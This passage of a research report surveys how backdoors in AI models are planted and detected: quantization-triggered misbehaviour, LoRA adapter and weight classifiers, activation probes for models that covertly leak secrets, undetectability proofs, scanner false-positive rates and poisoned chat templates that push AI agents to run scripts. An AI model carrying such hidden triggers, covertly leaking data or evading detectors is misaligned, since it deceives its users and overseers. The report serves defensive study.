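FlipGuard changes weights with large rounding errors. QuantGuard uses 1,000 ordinary examples to adjust the rounding decisions. Its 63% rate was an exception, as its other 35 rates were all 4% or lower. The noise result depends on using the right amount. A tenth as much noise left success rates of up to 48%, and ten times as much severely damaged the models.

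All the rounding-based defenses in the last column failed. They can only move a weight to another allowed value, which probably helps little when the allowed values themselves cause the problem.

ReQOR, Seo and colleagues' defense, corrects the effect of the rounded weights without changing the weights themselves. It feeds the same inputs to the full-precision and quantized versions of each part of the network and records the difference between their outputs. These differences lie mostly along a few directions, which ReQOR finds using 50 ordinary prompts. It then adds a small correction that restores the full-precision output along those directions. In three test cases, restoring the output along the 32 main directions reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while using 32 random directions left it between 12% and 85%.

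The full version of ReQOR increased the models' average size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which loses much of the saving from quantization. The small version increased it to only 2.90 GiB. Both versions require a full-precision model that behaves well, so they can't remove a behavior already active before quantization. Seo and colleagues didn't test ReQOR against an attacker who designed a model to defeat it.

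### Testing the model that will run

The most direct check is to test the model in the exact quantized form that its users will run, because a test of another form can easily miss the problem. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reported translation models that never confused friend and foe at 16 bits but swapped them in up to 85% of tests after quantization. The effect depended on the quantization method and the model's architecture as well as the number of bits.

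Liu and Yan also found that results depended on the quantization method. One of their altered models misbehaved in 87% of tests under AWQ, a common 4-bit method, but in none under another, GPTQ. Switching to GPTQ is not a reliable defense, though, because the adapters Li, Zhu and colleagues studied had success rates of 48% to 100% under it.

Two quantized copies of a model may differ even when they are made with the same method. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports harmless differences in 0.22% of the weights between quantized copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Most of these differences were tiny, and a tester can avoid them by testing the file that will be deployed.

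#### Comparing answers before and after quantization

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit, which gives the same questions to a model at full precision and in its quantized form. The tester divides the questions into groups, such as safe and unsafe content, and calculates for each group

H = answers that were acceptable before quantization but not after / questions in the group

The model fails the test if H exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. Improvements elsewhere don't offset new errors, so a problem confined to one group can't be averaged away.

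The experiment covered one clean and one altered adapter for each of three tasks, which were content moderation, judging the tone of financial news and choosing software functions. Each group had 60 questions. The tolerance was 12.5% for moderation, so eight new errors in a group meant failure, and 50% for the other two tasks. In 14 of the 15 combinations of task and quantization method, the audit caught the altered adapter in all 100 batches of questions, and in the other it did so in 99. It flagged the clean adapter in only two combinations, in 1% and 4% of batches.

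These false-positive rates measure how much the result varies with the choice of questions. They come from only three clean adapters, so they don't measure how much it would vary from one clean adapter to another. The need for high tolerances suggests that variation between adapters could matter, because quantization alone can cause many errors. For example, the clean financial adapter's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 96% to 79% under two of the five methods.

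If an adapter fails the audit, retraining may repair it. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained the altered adapters on the quantized base model with up to 256 trusted examples per task. The attack's average success rate fell from 75–99% to 0–6%, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights barely helped.

#### Behaviors that ordinary questions miss

The paired audit worked well partly because the altered adapters misbehaved on a whole category of ordinary inputs. If a hidden behavior affected only 1% of the questions in a group, a batch of 60 would contain no affected questions about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55) and would almost never contain the eight needed to fail a model at a tolerance of 12.5%. A behavior that requires a secret phrase could go undetected no matter how many ordinary questions were tested.

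The test also has to match the conditions of use. Liu and Yan ran an altered language model that could call software tools. Their benchmark didn't offer the model a particular reporting tool, and the model never misused that tool on ordinary requests. When they made the tool available, as a company might, the 4-bit model called it without being asked in all 10 runs, while the full-precision model never did.

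Liu and Yan recommend comparing a model's behavior at full precision and under each quantization setting, and also searching for secret conditions. Running a standard detector on the quantized model may not be enough for that search. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) cites an earlier, preliminary trial in which four defenses against hidden behavior performed worse under quantization, and adds that the effect depends on the dataset.

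## Can inspecting weights reveal a hidden behavior?

Inspecting weights can reveal some hidden behaviors, but the tester usually needs many similar models that are already labeled as clean or altered. The approach works best on small models and on adapters that resemble the labeled examples. For a few kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no practical test can work.

A hidden behavior is part of the model's calculations, unlike a payload in the low-order bits. Someone typically creates one by training the model on examples that pair a secret condition, called the trigger, with the wrong answer. This adjusts many weights in many layers by small amounts, as any training does. There may be no foreign bit string to find, and each weight can look ordinary on its own. A detector therefore has to learn how altered models, as a group, differ from clean ones.

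### Classifiers trained on labeled models

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round of its competition, teams received models labeled clean or altered and used them to build detectors. The organizers then tested the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried one of the simplest possible detectors, a weighted sum of the model's own weights:

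score = b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

Each w is a weight from the model. Logistic regression chooses b and the coefficients c so that altered models tend to score higher than clean ones. Many of the models had tens of millions of weights, far too many to fit a coefficient for each from a few hundred examples. Huster and colleagues therefore picked the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and from those the 1,000 weights that each did best at separating the labeled models on their own.

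They also used a clean reference model where they could. In most rounds, all models of one architecture had started from the same public model, so subtracting its weights left only the changes made by later training. Subtraction worked best when they also rescaled each block of weights to the same spread.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's classifier, which used summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and range. The table compares the two approaches by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the best result any other team had achieved when Huster and colleagues published.

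| Round and task | Labeled models | Linear, with reference | Linear, no reference | Summary statistics | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
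| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The reference model helped in rounds 10, 11 and 15, but the classifier did well there without it. The reference model made no difference in the reinforcement learning rounds, probably because those models started from random weights and had no common ancestor to subtract. These results are all AUCs, and neither source gives the false-positive rate a working detector would have.

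In Round 13, the test models had different triggers from the labeled ones and came from a different distribution, and the linear classifier did no better than guessing. The classifier doesn't always fail on a new trigger. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks, fitted the classifier to one kind of trigger and tested it on another. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, provided they first sorted the weights in each block by value.

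Sorting the weights helps when networks start from random weights, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary and the 500th weight in one network doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. Sorting discards these positions and keeps the values. In a separate 2022 competition with 250 labeled models per task, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognize traffic signs. For models fine-tuned from the same original model, the positions are informative, and sorting tended to make the results worse.

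The classifier generally required about 50 labeled models of the same architecture and task, which is a serious limitation. Round 9 had only about 23 for each combination, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. Even after Huster and colleagues added several times as many examples, the average AUC was only 0.77.

#### What is different about the weights?

Huster and colleagues compared altered and unaltered image classifiers from round 11 and found that their average weight sizes overlapped almost completely. They checked this because an altered model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which might require larger weights. A threshold on the average was right only half the time. A classifier that received the size of each block separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes do contain some information about whether a model was altered.

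Reese and colleagues describe one test with a clearer rationale. Suppose that a trigger makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whatever the picture shows. The last layer then has to map an unusually wide range of internal features to that answer. In many networks these features are never negative, so positive weights build up in the row for that answer. A tester can add up each row and check whether one total is an outlier.

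This test can work on a single model without labeled examples, although examples help set the threshold because clean models vary too. It depends on the trigger affecting every kind of input. If the trigger affects only pictures of wallets, for instance, the last layer is less likely to favor one answer so broadly.

### Larger models and weaker behaviors

The classifier based on summary statistics also did well in two rounds on malware detectors, with an AUC of 0.99 in each, but its AUC in a third was only 0.72. It checked all the models in 9 to 50 minutes in most rounds, but round 13 took about 34 hours because the team calculated many more features.

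The classifier's accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect in a large model, whereas a small one needs bigger, more visible changes. They add that the comparison is confounded because a larger model also gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more labeled examples to avoid fitting noise.

In later rounds, which used larger models, the most successful approach was usually trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. This takes far more computation than inspecting weights, but it can produce a trigger that a person can test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

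The competition may also have made detection look easier than it is, because the organizers selected models in which the hidden behavior worked reliably. In the main language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later took four detectors that had scored a perfect AUC in that round and tested them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. In the earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the problem may be specific to some detectors or to larger models, but 12 models are too few to tell.

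### Inspecting adapters

Adapters are easier to inspect than full models. In the most common type, LoRA, the file contains pairs of thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W in the base model:

W′ = W + BA

The adapter's product BA is the whole change to the base model's weights, so a tester doesn't have to subtract a reference model to find it. The adapter is also small, so fewer parameters could encode a hidden behavior.

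Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked at how concentrated this change is. A matrix acts along several independent directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure its strength along each, from strongest to weakest. The researchers expected a simple link between a trigger and a response to put most of the strength into a few directions. They measured this with the strongest direction's share of the total and with the entropy of the shares:

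E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ

H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ

The adapters in the main experiment had up to 16 directions per matrix. If all 16 were equally strong, E would be 6% and H would be 2.77. If one were ten times as strong as each of the others, E would rise to 40% and H would fall to 2.30.

The detector used these two measures and three others: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and how heavy-tailed its entries were. It calculated all five for each of four matrices in a single layer, which gave 20 features per adapter. Logistic regression then combined them into a score.

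Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a detector for each of three base models with about 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 altered adapters per model. They tested each detector on 50 more clean and 50 more altered adapters, and none made a mistake. An earlier version of the study, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered 500 adapters for one base model and reported 97% accuracy with a false-positive rate below 2%.

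The perfect score should be treated with caution because the altered test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the ones used for fitting, and the clean test adapters came from datasets the detector had already seen. Fifty clean adapters per base model are also too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent. Each base model needed its own detector because the most informative feature differed between models.

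In all three, the overall size of the change was the weakest feature. Used alone, it had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. This fits the TrojAI results and the comparison by Li, Zhu and colleagues, in which the clean and altered adapters were nearly equal in size.

The unevenness of the change across an adapter may be more useful than its total size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured how much the size of the change varied between parts of an adapter, after adjusting for their dimensions, and could separate clean adapters from altered ones with this number alone. The study compared this measure with a behavioral test that added various phrases before ordinary inputs and checked for unusual answers. The behavioral test was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it missed 4 or 5 of 30 altered adapters at a threshold that flagged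 no clean ones. The study included only four clean adapters, so it provides little evidence about the rate of false alarms.

*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, describes a two-stage approach to detecting altered LoRA models before deployment.

### Detectors that run the model

If the weights alone don't settle the question, a tester can run the model and look for signs of the hidden behavior, but quantization can interfere with this. *Quantization Blindspots*, a benchmark from December 2025, tested five defenses on image classifiers that gave a chosen answer when a small patch appeared in the picture. The combined detection rate was 20% at full precision and 0% after quantization to 8 bits, although the patch still triggered the chosen answer more than 99% of the time.

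Detection started at only 20%, or two successes in ten tests (five defenses on two datasets), before falling to zero. Both successes probably came from Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion that looks for the smallest image change that always produces the same answer. The other four defenses appear to have failed even before quantization. The benchmark therefore shows that one method stopped working on one kind of alteration, not that quantization defeats detectors in general.

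At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs but not on photographs of everyday objects. The software may explain part of this. Neural Cleanse needs gradients to guide its search, and standard 8-bit layers usually don't provide them. The 4-bit models only simulated quantization in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does provide them. If this is the reason, a defender who has the full-precision model can run the search on it, then test the quantized version with any trigger found.

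#### Reading internal activations

Other detectors examine activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates while processing an input. Two studies from 2026 apply this method to language models trained to leak secrets from their prompts, such as passwords. These models write normal-looking text whose word choices encode the secret for an outsider to decode. The detectors look only for this behavior, so they probably wouldn't find a model that, say, writes insecure code under a secret condition.

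*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) explains why examining the text is not enough. Steganalysis of text usually checks whether the model's word choices differ from those of a normal model. But harmless fine-tuning also changes word choices, and a leaking model can stay within the usual range.

Westphal and colleagues turned to the activations instead. A leaking model has to keep the secret available while it writes, so the secret should be easier to recover from its activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula for recovering the secret from the activations. In the later layers, the probe was up to 33% more accurate on leaking models than on their base models. The comparison with the base model is essential because any model that has read a secret will carry some trace of it.

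*Now You (Still) See Me* turned this difference into a yes-or-no detector. It used two probes, a linear one and a small neural network, and measured how closely their reconstructions matched the real secret. The researchers set the threshold by fitting the probes repeatedly to the clean base model and allowing a 5% false-positive rate. They flagged a model only if it passed the threshold at every layer they tracked.

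| Base model | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Detected | Detected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Detected | Missed |
| Ministral 8B | Detected | Detected |
| Qwen3 14B | Missed | Detected |
| Phi-4 14B | Detected | Detected |

Each probe found four of the five leaking models, and together they found all five. Models trained specifically to evade detection escaped both.

The 5% rate describes how much the result varies across repeated tests of an unmodified base model, not how often the detector would flag harmless fine-tuned models, which a tester would usually want to clear. Fine-tuning changes activations, and training a model to copy names or codes from its prompt might well make them easier to read from its activations.

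TrojAI's researchers used linear probes to tell when a language model's hidden behavior was active. Reese and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.993 when they used the best layer for each behavior. The timing of the response mattered most, with an average AUC of 0.998 for models trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for models trained to respond at a random later point. Fitting the probes required examples containing the trigger, so the probes could help monitor a known behavior but not discover an unknown one.

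### What the undetectability theorem proves

All of these detectors rely on a difference between clean and altered models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no efficient test can find such a difference. They considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key, which lets the company slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

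Their definition of "undetectable" compares how often a test flags altered models with how often it flags clean ones. The difference

detection rate − false-positive rate

must be so close to zero that it is useless in practice, for every test that runs in a reasonable time. A test that caught 90% of altered models would then also flag about 90% of clean ones.

They proved two main results, which give the tester different amounts of access.

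In the first, the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The result holds for any classifier, and its only assumption is one that most of modern cryptography also depends on: that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The altered classifier checks each input for a digital signature and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Without the key, a tester has no practical way to produce such an input. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

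The second result is much stronger, because the tester sees every weight and all the training data. It covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a bell curve and the offsets bᵢ at random, then trains only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden regularity. Finding the regularity would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard, even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer networks with ReLU, another common activation function, under a different hardness assumption.

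#### Why the theorem doesn't cover every network

The proof for visible weights requires a precise description of clean weights. That description is simple for these networks because the hidden layer's weights come directly from a random number generator. Ordinary training, however, changes the weights in every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula, and that in a network with many layers, a change in one layer affects every layer after it.

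Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for this reason. They leave open whether the hidden regularity could survive further training of the whole network. They also suggest that their definition probably doesn't cover alterations made by adding bad examples to the training data, the method used to make many of the models in detection studies. The theorem is therefore compatible with the good results from TrojAI, because it rules out a detector that works on every possible alteration but not one that catches the common kinds.

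### Later results on undetectability

Several researchers have tried to extend the theorem to more realistic networks. One approach applies to any neural network but uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making programs unreadable, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. Another builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that no efficient search can find an input that triggers the behavior, which would defeat trigger inversion. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), however, this approach doesn't make the altered weights fully indistinguishable from clean ones, so weight inspection might still work.

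In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) go further, with a result that covers a large class of deep feedforward networks and holds however much computing power the tester has. They prove that the weights of clean and altered models have almost the same probability distribution. The limit on classifiers for hidden files therefore applies here too, and even the best possible detector would be right barely more than half the time.

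The hidden ability only lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such inputs in a reasonable time. The theorem doesn't show that other behaviors, such as a language model inserting a brand name or leaking a password, can be hidden equally well.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that favors the defender when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so if it succeeds, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn.

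Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the altered models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

The argument about reconstructing a trigger rule assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the behavior. Someone screening an unfamiliar model usually has none. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained such examples by running an existing trigger inversion method and checking which of its proposed inputs set off the behavior. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight secret phrases, but failed in most runs with ten.

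## How many clean models would be flagged by mistake?

Nobody knows how often a payload detector would flag a clean model, because researchers have tested these detectors on very few clean models of realistic size. The best published result is no false alarms among 14 well-known networks, but with so few networks, the true rate could still be almost 20%. Even a 1% rate would be too high for a public hub, where it would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

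### What the published tests can rule out

If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, its chance of clearing all n clean models in a test is (1 − f)ⁿ. At a rate of 45%, the chance of clearing five in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So a test with five clean models and no false alarms rules out only rates above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general,

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. The first three rows of the table are tests from *Model X-Ray*, in which Gilkarov and Dubin turned weights into pictures. The others show how many clean models a stronger claim would need.

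| Clean models, none flagged | Rate could still be as high as | Published test of a payload detector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | MaleficNet test (probable result) |
| 5 | 45% | Networks with up to 10 million weights, depths of 6 bits or more |
| 14 | 19% | Networks with 10 to 100 million weights, depths of 16 bits or more |
| 299 | 1% | None |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | None |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% | None |

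Gilkarov and Dubin trained the detector 50 times, but this produced 250 verdicts on the same five small networks, so it doesn't help estimate how many clean models would be flagged by mistake. The three clean networks in the MaleficNet test have the same architectures as networks in the other two tests, so the study covers only 19 clean architectures in all.

Their earlier study had far more clean networks. A fifth of the STL10 collection is about 10,000 networks, and at depths of 20 bits or more, the accuracy of the raw-weight classifiers rounds to 1.00, so at most 0.5% of their verdicts were wrong. If every error was a false alarm, they flagged at most about 1% of the clean networks. But these networks all have the same architecture and only about 2,000 weights each, so the result can't be generalized to the models people download.

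A detector that classifies small groups of weights, like the XGBoost classifier Žeromskas and Medvedev tested, needs a second threshold for how many flagged groups make a whole model suspicious. Žeromskas and Medvedev don't give one. At the classifier's apparent false-positive rate of about 18%, a clean network with 100 million weights would have more than 17,000 flagged groups.

Testing each layer separately raises the false-positive rate for the whole model. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of clean layers and a model has 100 layers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the rate for the whole model at 1%, the rate per layer would have to be about 0.01%. Testing layers separately still makes sense when their histories differ, but it requires this much stricter threshold.

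### What a score of 0.85 guarantees

The best average score in *Model X-Ray*, 0.85, combines accuracy on clean models with accuracy on altered ones. Let a₀ be the first and A the weighted average of the second over all 23 depths. Then

0.85 = ½ × (a₀ + A), so a₀ = 1.7 − A

If a detector scores 0.85 and the score weights clean and altered models equally, it must have classified at least 70% of the clean models correctly, so it flagged at most 30% of them by mistake. A detector would get this score if it caught every altered model and flagged 30% of the clean ones, or if it flagged no clean models and missed 30% of the altered ones. The score doesn't distinguish between these two detectors, although they would work very differently for a model hub.

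The 70% is also only a minimum for the five clean networks in the test. Over 50 rounds of training, it would allow up to 75 false alarms in 250 verdicts. The false-alarm rate could be higher on other networks.

### Cover-source mismatch

These limits all assume that the clean models in the test are a random sample of the models the detector will later examine. Image researchers found that this assumption can fail badly when there is cover-source mismatch. A "cover" is the object that carries hidden data, and the mismatch occurs when a detector is trained on clean covers from a different source than the ones it later examines.

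*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists different camera sensors, settings, processing and image sizes among the causes of cover-source mismatch, and reports that the mismatch reduces classification performance. Researchers usually train detectors on standard collections of photographs, but *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) points out that an analyst can rarely tell which distribution a suspicious image comes from.

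A small shift in the scores of clean models can greatly increase the false-positive rate. Suppose that clean scores follow a bell curve and that a detector flags any model scoring more than two standard deviations above their average. It would flag 2.3% of clean models by mistake. If the scores of clean models from a second source were shifted up by one standard deviation, it would flag 16% of them, and with a shift of two standard deviations it would flag 50%.

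*Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022) cites earlier work on this problem, including a 2014 study of mismatch co-written by Fridrich, one of the inventors of RS analysis, and the ALASKA challenge, a contest meant to bring steganalysis closer to real-world images. Uspenskyi and Bondarchuk reported one measured case, in which SRNet performed poorly on unfamiliar photographs.

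#### Mismatch between models

The clearest example of false alarms on model files comes from DynaHug, a detector that watches what a program does when it loads a model. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested it on 252 clean models and 84 malicious ones, and it flagged all 336. They explain that DynaHug had learned normal behavior from text-generation models, so models for other tasks looked abnormal. The test didn't involve weight bits, but a detector that has learned what clean weights look like could fail in the same way.

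*Model X-Ray* provides the only evidence about false alarms on weights themselves, and it is partial. SRNet performed worse on the larger networks, but the paper doesn't separate false alarms from missed payloads, so the result doesn't show how many more clean models SRNet flagged on those networks.

Nobody seems to have measured a payload detector's false-positive rate across number formats, or on fine-tuned or merged models. The clean networks in the two main tests of *Model X-Ray* are unmodified float32 ImageNet classifiers from the Keras library. Model hubs contain a very different mixture, in which nearly all the language models are fine-tuned.

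Merging, which combines the weights of several models, could cause a test to flag a clean model. For example, the neighboring bfloat16 values 0.15625 and 0.157227 each end in 16 zero bits when stored as float32. Their average needs one more mantissa bit, so only its last 15 bits are zero. A blend of 30% of one and 70% of the other has no short binary form and would normally fill the whole mantissa with irregular bits. A test that requires 16 trailing zeros would flag both merged weights.

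In image steganalysis, *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes two remedies: training on a mixture of sources, or training one detector per source and using the closest match. The 2019 survey of deep learning adds a more cautious option, which is to detect the mismatch and refuse to give a verdict. For weights, one detector per source would mean separate detectors for float32 image classifiers and merged bfloat16 language models, for example. Each detector would need to be tested on about 300 clean examples, with no false alarms, to support a claimed false-alarm rate of 1%.

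### Why 1% is too high for a hub

On November 26, 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports the results. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 32,700 clean repositories in such a scan. Even if it also caught all five malicious ones, the chance that a flagged repository was malicious would be

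5 / (5 + 32,734) ≈ 0.015%

or about one in 6,500. This is the base-rate problem: when real cases are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, even if the detector is right 99% of the time.

The answer depends on how rare malicious models are, and estimates differ by about a factor of three. Ali and Case ran their own detector, ModelShield, on 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. They also cite an earlier study, MalHug, that found 91 among more than 705,000.

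| Search | Malicious models | Frequency | False alarms per real case at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 | 6,500 |
| MalHug | 91 of 705,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 77 |
| Ali and Case | 41 of 105,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 26 |

The last column assumes that the detector finds every malicious model. The searches had different targets, which probably explains much of the spread. Düzgün looked for poisoned chat templates and surplus data in files, while the other two looked for harmful code. None of them looked for payloads in low-order bits, so the frequency of such payloads is unknown and could be lower than any figure in the table.

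#### Where the five models hid their code

The five repositories contained GGUF files. A GGUF file stores its weights in blocks called tensors and usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of the models had a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. Their templates made the model print a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. The other three had only poisoned templates, which were meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

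None of this code was in the weights, and the scan was not designed to check them. ThreatRoundup reports parsing 572,184 chat templates. Düzgün's tool checks templates and hidden bytes, and can rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. It would miss a payload in the low-order bits, and the payload would remain in the rebuilt file.

The amount of data also suggests that the scan skipped the weights. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes. Scanning all of it in one day would require reading about 30 gigabytes per second. The count of five malicious models therefore covers only two kinds of attack and sets no upper limit on the number of models with hidden payloads.

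### Has anyone found a payload in weight bits outside a laboratory?

There seems to be no public report of a confirmed case of malware hidden in the low-order bits of a model's weights outside the laboratory. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* for the idea, but describes that line of work as laboratory studies.

The attacks that researchers have caught on hubs were simpler. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, had more than 200,000 downloads, and contained a script that fetched malware from elsewhere (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). In November, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) described a fake language model whose files were a program for stealing passwords. A second model from the same account had no weights.

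Attackers may have little reason to hide a payload in weight bits, because they still need separate software to extract and run it. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there are no cases, since none of the scanning services that hubs describe seems to check for payloads hidden this way.

### What hubs and commercial scanners check

Hugging Face combines ordinary antivirus software with tools that look for dangerous code. Its *Malware Scanning* page states that the hub scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco supplies an updated version of the ClamAV engine. However, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the hub's documentation now limits this check to files under 2 GB. A bfloat16 model with more than a billion weights exceeds this limit if it is stored in one file.

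A bigger obstacle than size is that antivirus programs mostly recognize known malware, often by a distinctive run of bytes, and a payload spread over the last few bits of many weights doesn't leave such a run in the file. The same limitation probably applies to VirusTotal, which compares files with a large malware database. According to a summary of Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, VirusTotal covers more than 2.2 million public repositories of models and datasets.

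Commercial model scanners look mainly for code that could run when someone loads a file. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* lists malicious payloads and risky code-execution logic, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that the code inside model files is not always malicious. Neither mentions a statistical test of the weights. Gilkarov and Dubin wrote in 2023 that model checks covered antivirus scanning and unsafe file loading but not steganography, and the scanner descriptions available in 2026 suggest that this is still true.

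False alarms are hard to limit even when a scanner looks for something as definite as a dangerous function. Ali and Case compared several of these tools on the same 252 clean and 84 malicious models.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | False-positive rate | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 0 | 0% | 37 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 6.3% | 9 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 6.3% | 5 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 36% | 2 |
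| Fickling | 252 | 100% | 82 |

ModelScan's 16 false alarms came from a Python function that ordinary models routinely use. ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, avoids this by running the model and flagging only harmful actions. It missed 37 malicious models, mostly because their code did nothing harmful when it ran. It flagged none of the 252 clean models, but with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would be about 39,000 repositories on Hugging Face.

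Model hubs already see a flag rate of about this size. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, another of Hugging Face's partners, had examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. Many of these are probably false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face aren't always malicious, and that some malicious models don't get the mark. JFrog advertises that its own scanner removes 96% of the false positives there.

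### What rate would be low enough?

The false-positive rate a hub can tolerate depends on how many alarms its staff can investigate. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 uploads over six weeks, or 2,500 a day, so Hugging Face receives at least that many daily.

| False-positive rate | False alarms among 3.27 million repositories | Among 2,500 uploads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,700 | 25 a day |
| 0.1% | 3,270 | 2 or 3 a day |
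| 0.01% | 327 | 1 every four days |
| 0.001% | 33 | 1 every 40 days |

A false-positive rate near 0.1% can be acceptable if flagged models are easy to check. A survey of chat templates described on Ecosyste.ms flagged about 70 of more than 116,000 GGUF models, or 0.06%, and further inspection found no threats beyond one known exploit. But people can check a chat template by reading it, which they can't do with the low-order bits of weights.

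An alarm about low-order bits gives the reviewer nothing to read. If the suspected payload is encrypted, even the right bits would look like noise when extracted, and the uploader may have an innocent explanation that nobody can check. A hub would therefore need a lower false-alarm rate, probably 0.01% or less, before it could act on such alarms. To demonstrate that rate, a detector would have to scan about 30,000 varied clean models without a false alarm. If weight payloads were as rare as the five models in the November scan, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.5 in a million for half of the alarms to be real.

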